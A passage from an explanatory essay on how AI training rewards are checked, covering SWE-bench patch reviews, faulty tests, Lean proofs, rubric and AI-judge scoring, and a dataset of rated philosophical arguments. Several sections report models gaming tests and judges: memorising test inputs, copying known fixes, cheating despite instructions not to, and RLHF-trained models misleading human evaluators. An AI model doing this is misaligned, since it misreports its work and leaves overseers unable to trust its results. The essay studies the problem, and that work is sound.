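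METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used real maintainers and a larger sample. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 problems from open-source software, each with tests taken from the human fix. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed changes to the code, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

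Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of these, so METR divided every approval rate by 68 percent, which turns a raw score of 34 percent into 50 percent. Even after this correction, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

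METR doesn't take this as proof that the models couldn't have done better. Each model had one attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. The newest model in the study was also more than a year old by December 2026. But the result shows how much maintainers expect from a patch that their tests don't measure. Developers could automate some of these checks, such as enforcing formatting rules, but it's harder to automate judging whether the documentation is clear or the code will be easy to change later.

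### Faulty tests

A patch can also pass because the check runs only some of the developers' tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 studies on the subject. In one, researchers ran all of the developers' tests on 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and 68 of them, about 8 percent, failed.

The same researchers then fed generated inputs to each patched program and to the human-repaired version. The two versions behaved differently for 260 patches. The researchers inspected 77 of those by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but couldn't decide about the other 51. To tell whether a difference from the human fix is an error, someone has to know what the program should have done, and the bug reports often didn't make that clear.

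Stricter tests catch more bad patches but can also reject good ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generated plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to reject them. Wu and colleagues report that the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20 percent. But for 53 of the 500 problems, the first set of new tests required details of the human fix that another correct fix might not share, so the team had to revise or remove those tests.

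OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) mainly reports false fails. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent. One problem's tests require a function name that the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. Another problem's tests cover three bugs, but its description mentions only one.

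OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. Still, 59.4 percent of 138 is 82 problems, which is 16 percent of the full 500 even if all the others are sound. METR got a more favourable result. Its maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of them. Both results may be correct, because METR's patches came from only three projects, and a patch that fails a faulty test may also be wrong for another reason.

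Faulty tests can also reward memorization. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the description, for some problems. A model that has memorized the fix can supply the function name that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information given.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 percent of the new problems were also broken. Some had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

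### How often models exploit tests

A check becomes less trustworthy when a model revises its work to pass it, even without further training. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models revised their patches using tests written by an AI system. After the revisions, a net 22 more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed those tests, but only 8 more passed both those tests and the hidden ones.

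*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 30 programming projects, from a small data reader to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features, as a real user would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the rows, while a hidden test might do both in a single query.

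The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but those using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gap tended to be larger on bigger projects. It was at most 21 points on projects of fewer than 10,000 lines, but on some projects of more than 25,000 lines an agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones. In one extreme case, an agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

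Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too broad. As *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, a program can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones without any cheating. An agent may build every feature honestly and still fail to make them work together. Such failures may explain why weaker models had larger gaps. The results are therefore better evidence of how much visible tests overstate the quality of the work than of how often models cheat.

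METR looks for cheating by examining what a model did during each attempt. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported detecting cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test.

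The same month, the company behind the code editor Cursor published an audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. According to Rogero's summary, an AI auditor judged that 63 percent of the model's successful solutions came from finding a known fix instead of working one out.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor's audit found that they generally do, with OpenAI's GPT models as an exception. *EvilGenie* (2025), another test of programming agents, found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less, but it doesn't rule out that cheating has moved to harder problems. It also found far more cheating on ambiguous problems, so clearer task descriptions may help.

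Asking a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. In METR tests from 2025 that Rogero cites, a model exploited the scoring in 80 percent of attempts, and asking it not to cheat did not change that rate. The rate was 70 percent when the prompt asked it not to "reward hack" and 95 percent when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

### Proving the wrong statement

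A formal proof removes one large source of false passes, because it covers every case instead of a sample. But a proof checker such as Lean checks only the theorem as stated, which may not be the intended one.

Suppose a company wants a program proven to sort its invoices by date, and an engineer writes the requirement as "the output is in date order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has nothing out of order. Lean would correctly accept the proof, because the engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same invoices as the input.

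Mathematical statements can be wrong in less obvious ways. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, because they can't be negative. Dividing by zero also gives 0 instead of an error. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore mean something different for some inputs. A theorem can also have assumptions that contradict each other, and then any conclusion follows. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime, because there are no such numbers.

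The false-pass arithmetic applies again when a model translates the statements. Suppose it translates 1,000 open conjectures and accidentally turns 50 of them into easy statements. If it then proves all 50 easy ones and 1 percent of the other 950, it will have about 60 proofs, and more than 80 percent of them will be of the wrong statement. Those proofs do little harm if they are only for practice, but announcing them as solutions would be a serious problem.

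Reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than reading the proof. Experts wrote and reviewed the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make a proof easier. People can also test a definition on small cases. An engineer who tried the invoice requirement on three invoices would see that it accepts an empty list. But small cases reveal only the mistakes someone thinks to look for.

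### Grading each step

Even when the question is the intended one and the answer is right, the reasoning may be wrong, as with the pupil who cancelled the sixes in 16/64. An obvious remedy is to score each step as well as the answer. With *step-level rewards*, as Pan and colleagues define them, a response with *K* steps gets a score after each one, and training raises the expected total R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K. A mistake in line 3 then lowers the total even if the final answer is right.

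In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this to logic puzzles such as "Everyone who passed the exam had studied. Maria studied. Did Maria pass?" The right answer is "unknown", because Maria may have studied and failed. For each puzzle, the model had to write separate cases for "true", "false" and "unknown" before answering. Lean checked the proofs in the first two.

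A model might offer an invalid proof that Maria passed and still give the right answer, "unknown". Outcome scoring would reward the whole response, including the bad proof. VeriLogic gives each case its own advantage, which affects only that case's tokens, so training can discourage the bad proof while rewarding the right answer. Across six sets of puzzles, VeriLogic beat the best competing method by an average of 1.83 percent for one model, 5.00 percent for another and 6.39 percent for a third. The system also lets the trained model repair proofs that Lean rejects, so the step scores may explain only part of the improvement.

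Step-level grading takes much more checking. If each of the 5.3 million attempts used to train R1-Zero had 30 steps, grading them all would take about 160 million judgements. Even a grader that wrongly rejects only 2 percent of sound steps will reject at least one step in 45 percent of sound 30-step solutions. If the grader is a model that learned from examples, the model being trained may learn to exploit its flaws too. DeepSeek tried a trained step grader while developing R1 and gave it up, partly because of reward hacking and partly because it is hard to define a single step in ordinary reasoning.

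The method has looked more promising where a program can check the steps, but even there it may not produce many more right answers. When Kim and colleagues scored the claims in their chess model's analysis, the model's moves were consistent with its analysis far more often but were hardly any better. That would hardly justify the extra checking for someone who only wants a good move. The consistency matters much more to someone who wants to learn from the analysis, or who has no engine to check the move.

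## Can rubrics and AI judges replace an automatic checker?

No program can tell whether a reply to a worried patient is good advice, or whether a short story is worth reading. Developers who want to train a model on such tasks need another source of scores, and every source they have tried relies on some judgement by people or another model. The amount of judgement varies a lot, from methods that search an answer for keywords to those that ask a language model whether a piece of writing is as good as an expert's.

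### Human preferences

The method that turned language models into chatbots relies on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts these choices. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that 73 percent of people will prefer A. Once it predicts well, it can score millions of answers without more human work. Training a language model to earn higher scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

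The ground truth here is what people liked, which isn't always what was correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied question answering and programming, where the researchers could check the answers separately. Training on an imperfect reward taught the models to persuade human evaluators, including of wrong answers. For comparison, the researchers rewarded models only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In question answering, this reward didn't encourage better explanations, so they were generally unconvincing and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

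Reward models also become less reliable as training goes on. Pan and colleagues explain that the model being trained starts to produce answers unlike any the reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on making grading criteria harder to exploit, cites a 2023 finding that optimising a model against one reward model for too long lowers the score its answers get from a more trusted reward model.

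### Matching a good answer

If someone has already written a good answer, a program can do most of the scoring. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had a language model read each reference answer in advance, list its key points and pick out short keywords for each. During training, ordinary code finds those keywords in the new answer and compares their order with the reference. The score for a key point is

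(keywords that appear in the same order in both texts) / (keyword mentions in whichever text has more)

Suppose a reference answer about a minor burn mentions "cool", "water", "twenty minutes" and "cover", in that order. An answer with "cool", "water" and "cover" scores 3/4, or 0.75. An answer that repeats all four terms for a total of 12 mentions scores only 4/12, or 0.33. The final score is the average of this keyword score and a style score, which small programs compute by checking things like length and formatting.

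With this method, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 31.1 on five tests of open-ended tasks. It averaged 28.8 when a reward model supplied the training scores and 28.3 when an AI judge with a checklist did. Training it to imitate ten times as many reference answers gave 30.5. The method's scoring adds less than 1 percent to training time compared with assigning random scores.

The result depends heavily on the details of the formula. When the researchers only counted how many keywords appeared, the average fell to 17.8, because the model learned to write very long answers that covered as many keywords as possible.

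Even the better formula can misjudge answers. "Never cool a burn under water for twenty minutes, and don't cover it" has all four keywords in the right order, so it would get full marks for content while giving the opposite advice. A good answer that takes a different approach from the reference would score badly. The researchers used three references per question and took the best match for each key point, but this raised the average only from 30.7 to 31.1. The references also came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, so the method mainly rewards answers for resembling that model's.

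### Rubrics

A rubric allows more variety, because a judge can recognise a point in any wording. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions in this way:

1. A strong language model reads a question and its reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria for a good answer.
2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, which sets the criterion's weight.
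3. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
4. An AI judge decides which criteria each answer meets.
5. GRPO makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

The score is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight. For the burn question, a short rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | Yes |
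| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | No |
| Avoids recommending butter or ice | 2 | Yes |

This answer scores (5 + 2)/(5 + 3 + 2), or 0.7. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, such as "the final answer matches the key". Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better than adding up the weights, though it makes a score harder to explain.

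Training with rubrics improved results by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, compared with using a judge that gave one overall mark without a rubric. The smaller gain is better evidence because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, whereas on HealthBench the same model, GPT-4o-mini, gave both the training and test scores.

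A further experiment used 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and varied what the judge had during training:

| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither a reference answer nor a rubric | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

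Much of the benefit therefore depends on someone having already produced a good answer. Rubrics written for each question also did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise".

### How models fool the judge

Several of the same researchers later tested how well these scores hold up. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained one copy of a model against GPT-4o-mini and another against a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then regraded the answers. The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had only just begun to credit, and counted how often all three panel members rejected the credit:

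| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had looked like a much safer judge. Only about 10 percent of its decisions on medical answers were false passes, measured against the panel's majority. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that training steers a model towards the judge's mistakes, as it did with the trick that always passes. On HealthBench, the model trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained against the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

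The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated, or accepted a general discussion of the topic in place of the specific claim. For example, if a criterion says the answer should list the signs of an infected burn, a judge making the third kind of mistake would accept "watch out for infection". The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

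The rubrics themselves had a separate problem that a better judge did not solve. Even when the training judge was strong, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria reward an answer for including something, so a model can raise its score by adding claims, and the rubric may not penalise false ones.

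Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that takes little compute to measure. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. This gap shrinks while the model is learning what the rubric asks for. In the runs with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising almost to the end.

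Another way to study the problem is to plant a flaw on purpose. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added 0.5 to an AI judge's score whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as praising itself or using certain words. Because they knew the flaw, they could track the score with and without the bonus. They tried four flaws on two kinds of task, and the model learned to exploit the flaw in six of the eight cases, starting between training steps 68 and 478. From then on, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

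The model found a flaw sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers. On one set of tasks, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and the model started exploiting them at step 116. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model didn't start exploiting it until step 478. In two of the eight cases the model never discovered the flaw, probably because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance on that kind of task.

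Training with the self-praise bonus made the model worse at following instructions. It scored 23.7 percent on a separate test of that skill, compared with 31.7 percent before training and 33.3 percent after training without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a general test that uses an AI judge, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the one trained without the bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors similar answers to the judge used in training. If so, adding a second AI judge gives little protection unless it has different weaknesses from the first.

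### Changing the criteria during training

One defence is to change what the judge rewards before the model has time to exploit it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained on a single criterion for stories, such as plot coherence, kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of its stories rose only until about step 100 and then fell. The researchers therefore started with one criterion and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion always gets half of the weight, and the older ones share the rest.

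They also replaced marks with comparisons. The model writes eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compares every pair on each criterion. A story's score on a criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. With three criteria in use, the weights are ¼, ¼ and ½. A story that beats five others on the first criterion, four on the second and six on the newest scores

¼ × 5/7 + ¼ × 4/7 + ½ × 6/7 = 0.75

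Comparing stories in pairs still gives useful feedback once most of them are good, when a judge that gives marks might award all eight 9 out of 10. But eight stories make 28 pairs, so judging every pair on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons for each prompt.

The judge was a frozen copy of the original 4-billion-parameter model, so the method needed no reference answers and no stronger model. It relies on the model being better at recognising a good story than at writing one. With a fixed rubric, progress levelled off after a few hundred steps, while the new method was still improving after 1,000. On one writing test, GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's stories over the original's in 73.9 percent of comparisons, against 57.5 percent for the model trained with the fixed rubric. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs and preferred the trained model 70.5 percent of the time. On HealthBench,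 the method improved the score by 14.6 percent, slightly more than rubrics written for each question (13.5 percent).

The judge's preferences are the only ground truth during this training, so the human comparisons are the most important result. The size of the gain also depends on who judges the stories and how. On another test, Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories in 59 percent of direct comparisons, but it scored them slightly lower than the original model's when it used a rubric (40.0 versus 40.8 out of 100).

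*RubricArmor* lists other defences, such as combining several reward models or leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step. When Motwani and colleagues left out criteria at random, the win rate of the fixed rubric rose from 57.5 to 65.7 percent on one writing test but fell from 61.1 to 55.4 percent on another. *RubricArmor*'s own approach is to look for faults in the rubric and repair them before training starts, which developers could combine with any of the other defences.

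### Hiding a fact in the task

In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to create a right answer for tasks that don't have one, using a party game in which players try to identify a spy. Five copies of a model each write a summary of the same government report. Four have the full report, but the fifth, the spy, has a copy missing 20 percent of the text. All five then read the summaries and vote on who the spy is. A program chose the spy, so it can check every vote.

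Voters earn a reward for naming the spy. Writers earn more when fewer players suspect them. If the spy gets *m* votes and the other writers average *a* votes each, then in the simplest version the spy's reward is

−(m − a)

and another writer who gets *v* votes earns

(m − a)/4 − (v − a)

Suppose the spy gets three votes and two of the other writers get one each, so *a* is 0.5. The spy earns −2.5. The two writers who got one vote earn 0.125 each, and the two who got none earn 1.125 each. The rewards add up to zero, so one writer's reward can rise only if another's falls.

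The researchers used the same game for creative writing, with part of the prompt missing. Ten doctoral students ranked stories without knowing which model had written them. They ranked the trained model above the original for 80 percent of the prompts in one set and 85 percent in another. In GPT-4o's evaluation, the method did about as well as training with GPT-4o as a rubric judge, which cost about $900 extra. This comparison could understate the game's results, because GPT-4o may have been biased towards the model it had helped to train.

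As the paper says, these scores need no outside judge, but the game still contains judges. The quality of a summary, unlike a vote, has no right answer, and a writer's reward depends on how the other copies of the model judge its work. The paper's outline of the algorithm calls the writers' reward "non-verifiable". The hidden fact provides a reliable way to train the voters, which proved important. In a version of the game about mathematics, the model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 68.2 to 79.5 percent when the voters and writers both learned, but only to 72.3 percent when the voters stayed fixed.

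The game also rewards a spy for inventing something plausible to fill the gap. The other four players can catch an invented finding in a government report because they have the full text. But an invented detail in a story may be what a good writer would add, so votes on stories depend much more on taste.

### Grading proofs written in ordinary language

A mathematical proof in ordinary language is either valid or not, but no program can check it directly. DeepSeek left such proofs out when it trained R1. Its later model *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) learned both to write them and to grade them, and did well on competition mathematics. At first, people supplied the ground truth by grading a set of proofs, and the grader learned to find faults and give similar grades.

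A grader trained only to give the right grade can learn to make up its reasons. If it gives a bad proof a low grade because "step 4 lacks justification", the grade is correct even if step 4 is fine and the real error is in step 9. DeepSeek therefore added meta-verification, which checks whether the faults the grader reports are really there.

The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work, and its reward depends partly on how accurate that assessment is. If a proof has a gap, the model gets a higher reward for reporting the gap than for claiming that the proof is complete, and a still higher one for fixing the gap before submitting the proof.

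As the proofs got harder, DeepSeek used more computing power to check them instead of asking people to grade them. Suppose a single reading has a 30 percent chance of finding a particular gap. At least one of sixteen independent readings would find it 99.7 percent of the time. But if each reading also has a 5 percent chance of reporting a fault that isn't there, sixteen readings of a correct proof would produce at least one false report 56 percent of the time. Repeated reading is therefore useful only if there is a way to separate the real faults from the false ones.

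The readings aren't really independent, since the same model does all of them and may miss the same error every time. A model that writes proofs for this grader could learn to hide gaps in steps the grader doesn't check. Lean doesn't have this weakness, but someone first has to translate the proof into its language.

### Learning from expert writing

Writing has no steps that can be checked for validity, and AI judges are poor at assessing its quality. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from well-written research papers and had leading models write a replacement of about the same length. AI judges preferred the model's version to the human expert's in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of cases, depending on the models involved. With an ordinary AI-written rubric, they scored the model's version higher every time. Training against such a judge would teach a model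 to write less like an expert.

The ordinary rubrics listed claims and results that a section should mention. Models scored well by summarizing the whole paper in every section, while the human authors lost marks for details they had left out on purpose.

The researchers assumed that the expert's version was better and searched for a rubric that scored it higher. One model wrote the instructions for producing rubrics, identified where the resulting rubrics favoured the wrong version, and revised the instructions. After a few rounds, the average score in a small validation set had risen from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fallen from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's sections. The new rubrics rewarded careful selection and keeping to the purpose of the section.

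Such a rubric might reward writing for seeming human rather than for being good. To guard against this, the researchers told the model revising the instructions not to rely on superficial clues, and they tested the result on papers of different quality. The human advantage over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers but 0.37 for poorly written ones, which suggests that the rubric measures quality to some extent.

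They then used the rubrics to train a 27-billion-parameter model on three kinds of writing. In these results, the human version always scores 10:

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sections of research papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

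These scores are biased towards the trained model, because it had practised on some or all of the rubrics used in the test. When the researchers compared outputs without knowing which model had written them, they preferred the trained model to the original by 16 to 2 for paper sections and 19 to 1 for stories. The margins are large, but the samples are small and the researchers were judging a method they had designed. They attribute the weak Wikipedia result partly to the AI judge used in training, which was not good enough to tell expert articles from the model's.

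The model also learned to exploit the rubrics. After one round of training on paper sections, it scored 11.0 on its training rubrics, better than the human authors. On new rubrics written to target its remaining faults, it scored 7.0, while the untrained model scored 10.4. A second round of training on both sets of rubrics fixed most of this problem.

The rubrics missed some changes. In the story task, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. The researchers reduced the average to 20 by adding a simple program that compared features such as sentence length and punctuation with the human text, and the rubric score did not change. A judge can therefore work better alongside an automatic checker, because each catches problems the other misses.

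### Testing whether a judge lasts

Most of this research uses short training runs. The story-writing run, one of the longest, lasted about 1,300 steps, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400. Flaws can take a long time to surface. A study that stopped at step 400 would have missed two of the six cases in which the model eventually exploited a planted flaw.

A convincing test would train a model against the judge long after its scores had stopped rising quickly, and have experts grade samples blind at regular intervals. If the judge is sound, the experts' grades should keep rising with the judge's scores, and the experts should reject only a small, steady share of the judge's newly awarded points. GPT-OSS-120B came fairly close in the medical runs, but the graders rejected a steady 15 to 21 percent of its newly awarded points, which is not a small share. The graders were also AI models, which may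 make some of the same mistakes as the judge. The experts would need to grade some samples without the rubric too, since grading without it revealed the problem of long and inaccurate answers.

Researchers can test an AI judge on tasks that have an answer key. They could train a model on mathematics using scores from a judge that reads only the written solution, and use the key only to measure the results. If the judge's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell, the model would have learned to write wrong solutions that the judge scores highly. Failing this test would be a strong reason to doubt the judge's scores on essays, though passing it wouldn't prove that those scores could be trusted.

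The model in training should also be about as capable as its judge, because a company training the world's best model has no stronger model to use as a judge. In many of these experiments the judge was far larger, with 120 billion parameters against 7 billion in one case and 2.4 trillion against 27 billion in another. The story-writing experiment is encouraging because a small model improved for more than 1,000 steps with only its original version as the judge. But ordinary readers can tell when a story has improved, whereas philosophy has no answer key to hold back and experts often disagree about which argument is better.

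## Judging philosophical arguments without an answer key

A researcher who tests a model on a disputed philosophical question has no correct answer to compare with the model's. One way round this is to grade the arguments and leave the conclusion open. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, take this approach to what they call conceptual questions, which meet two conditions:

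- nobody has realistic access to the right answer, and there is no widely accepted method for finding it
- people can make progress by considering and debating arguments

Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, but whether the Riemann hypothesis is true is not, because mathematicians have always agreed that a valid proof or a counterexample would settle it. Many subjects contain both kinds of question. In voting theory, for example, a proof can show that some requirements contradict each other, but not which requirements a fair voting system should meet.

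The approach depends on the claim that people can judge arguments more easily than conclusions, especially when they can see what each argument is responding to. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it runs into trouble when an infinite amount of well-being is at stake. A reader can see that this is a sensible objection without deciding whether utilitarianism is true. The reader can also see that the objection is nearly irrelevant if Alice has said she is discussing only finite cases.

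Cooper and colleagues also claim that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions. They support this by pointing out that people normally use arguments to form views on philosophical questions. That shows people find arguments useful, but it's weak evidence that arguments make those views more accurate, and stronger evidence is hard to get without an answer key.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

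Since David Hume in the eighteenth century, many philosophers have thought that no conclusion about what *ought* to be the case follows from premises about what *is* the case. One text in the dataset offers this counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to the text, both premises are purely descriptive, since premise 1 is about what someone believes and premise 2 is about whether those beliefs are true. If so, the argument derives an "ought" from an "is".

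One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Another objects that the "ought" is hidden in premise 2. Three experts rated both critiques from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, and Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the critique of premise 1:

| Dimension | Critique of premise 1: experts | Critique of premise 1: Claude Opus 4 | Critique of premise 2: experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
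| Centrality: how much the attacked claims matter | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength: how far the critique refutes them | 0.00–0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness: how much of the critique is true | 0.00–0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Dead weight: content that adds nothing | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Single issue: whether it sticks to one point | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00–0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95–1.00 |

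The critique of premise 1 fails because the premise makes no moral claim, even though it contains the word "ought". It only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks that nobody is ever obliged to do anything could accept it. In the same way, "Tom believes the earth is flat" can be true even though the earth is round. But premise 2 implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, that person ought to do it. This is a moral claim, and the argument can't reach its conclusion without it.

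An example from the logician Arthur Prior also shows that the presence of the word "ought" alone shows little about an argument. As Pigden (2025) explains in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's book of that name, if many people in England drink tea, it follows that either many of them do or "all New Zealanders ought to be shot". The conclusion contains an "ought", but the inference is just as valid if the second half is "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". Pigden, Russell and others have proved more careful versions of Hume's thesis that allow for such cases.

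Claude Opus 4 identified premise 1 as a description of a belief but still concluded that it "smuggles in normative content". That objection works against many other arguments, which may be why the model raised it here. Cooper and colleagues consider this a typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion with little reasoning, though it was one of the model's largest errors on the dataset. They found that adding worked examples to the prompt prevented some failures of this kind.

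Philosophers still argue about inferences like this one. *More Bad News for the Logical Autonomy of Ethics* (Nelson, 2007) is part of a long exchange about them, and Pigden replied to Nelson in a July 2026 talk. Pigden's answer depends on what it means to call a belief true. If it means asserting the belief's content, the argument is valid, but its premises already contain a moral claim. On another theory of truth, the argument is valid only with a further premise, which also contains a moral claim.

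Pigden therefore agrees with the experts that an "ought" conclusion requires an "ought" premise. But the critique they rated nearly perfect treats the argument as valid, which would be a mistake under the other theory of truth, so even a score that high can depend on an assumption that some philosophers reject.

### How the ratings work

The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset consists of texts that take a position, critiques of those texts, and expert ratings of the critiques. The topics include ethics, the philosophy of mind, politics, AI safety and decision theory (the study of how to make rational choices).

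The product of strength and centrality measures how much a critique should lower a reader's confidence in the position. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50 percent chance of being true, and that either would be enough to make Z true. Z then has a 75 percent chance. Refuting X would lower that by a third, to 50 percent, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the attack only halves the reader's confidence in X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. The chance of Z then falls by a sixth, from 75 to 62.5 percent.

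Under the rubric, a critique also gains no strength from saying "most philosophers reject this view", or from complaining that a position "does not justify its claims" without naming a specific flaw. Adding bad arguments to a good one doesn't usually reduce strength, but it reduces correctness and can lower the overall score. A perfect refutation surrounded by confused and mistaken text might get 0.5 overall.

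The dataset has grown since the 2025 paper. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe the version that they were using in August 2026:

| | 2025 paper | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques that Emery Cooper did not rate | 5 | 16 |

To score a model, the researchers ask it to rate the same critiques. According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Random ratings would score about 0. The researchers estimate that an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings contain some noise.

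### One person's opinion?

Since Cooper rated nearly every critique, a model could do well on LMCA by learning what Cooper likes. To test this, three colleagues rated some of the same critiques. Cooper and colleagues report the average gap between each colleague's ratings and Cooper's first ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the different dimensions. For comparison, they also give the gap for GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025:

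| Colleague | Critiques in common | Colleague's gap from Cooper | GPT-5's gap from Cooper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

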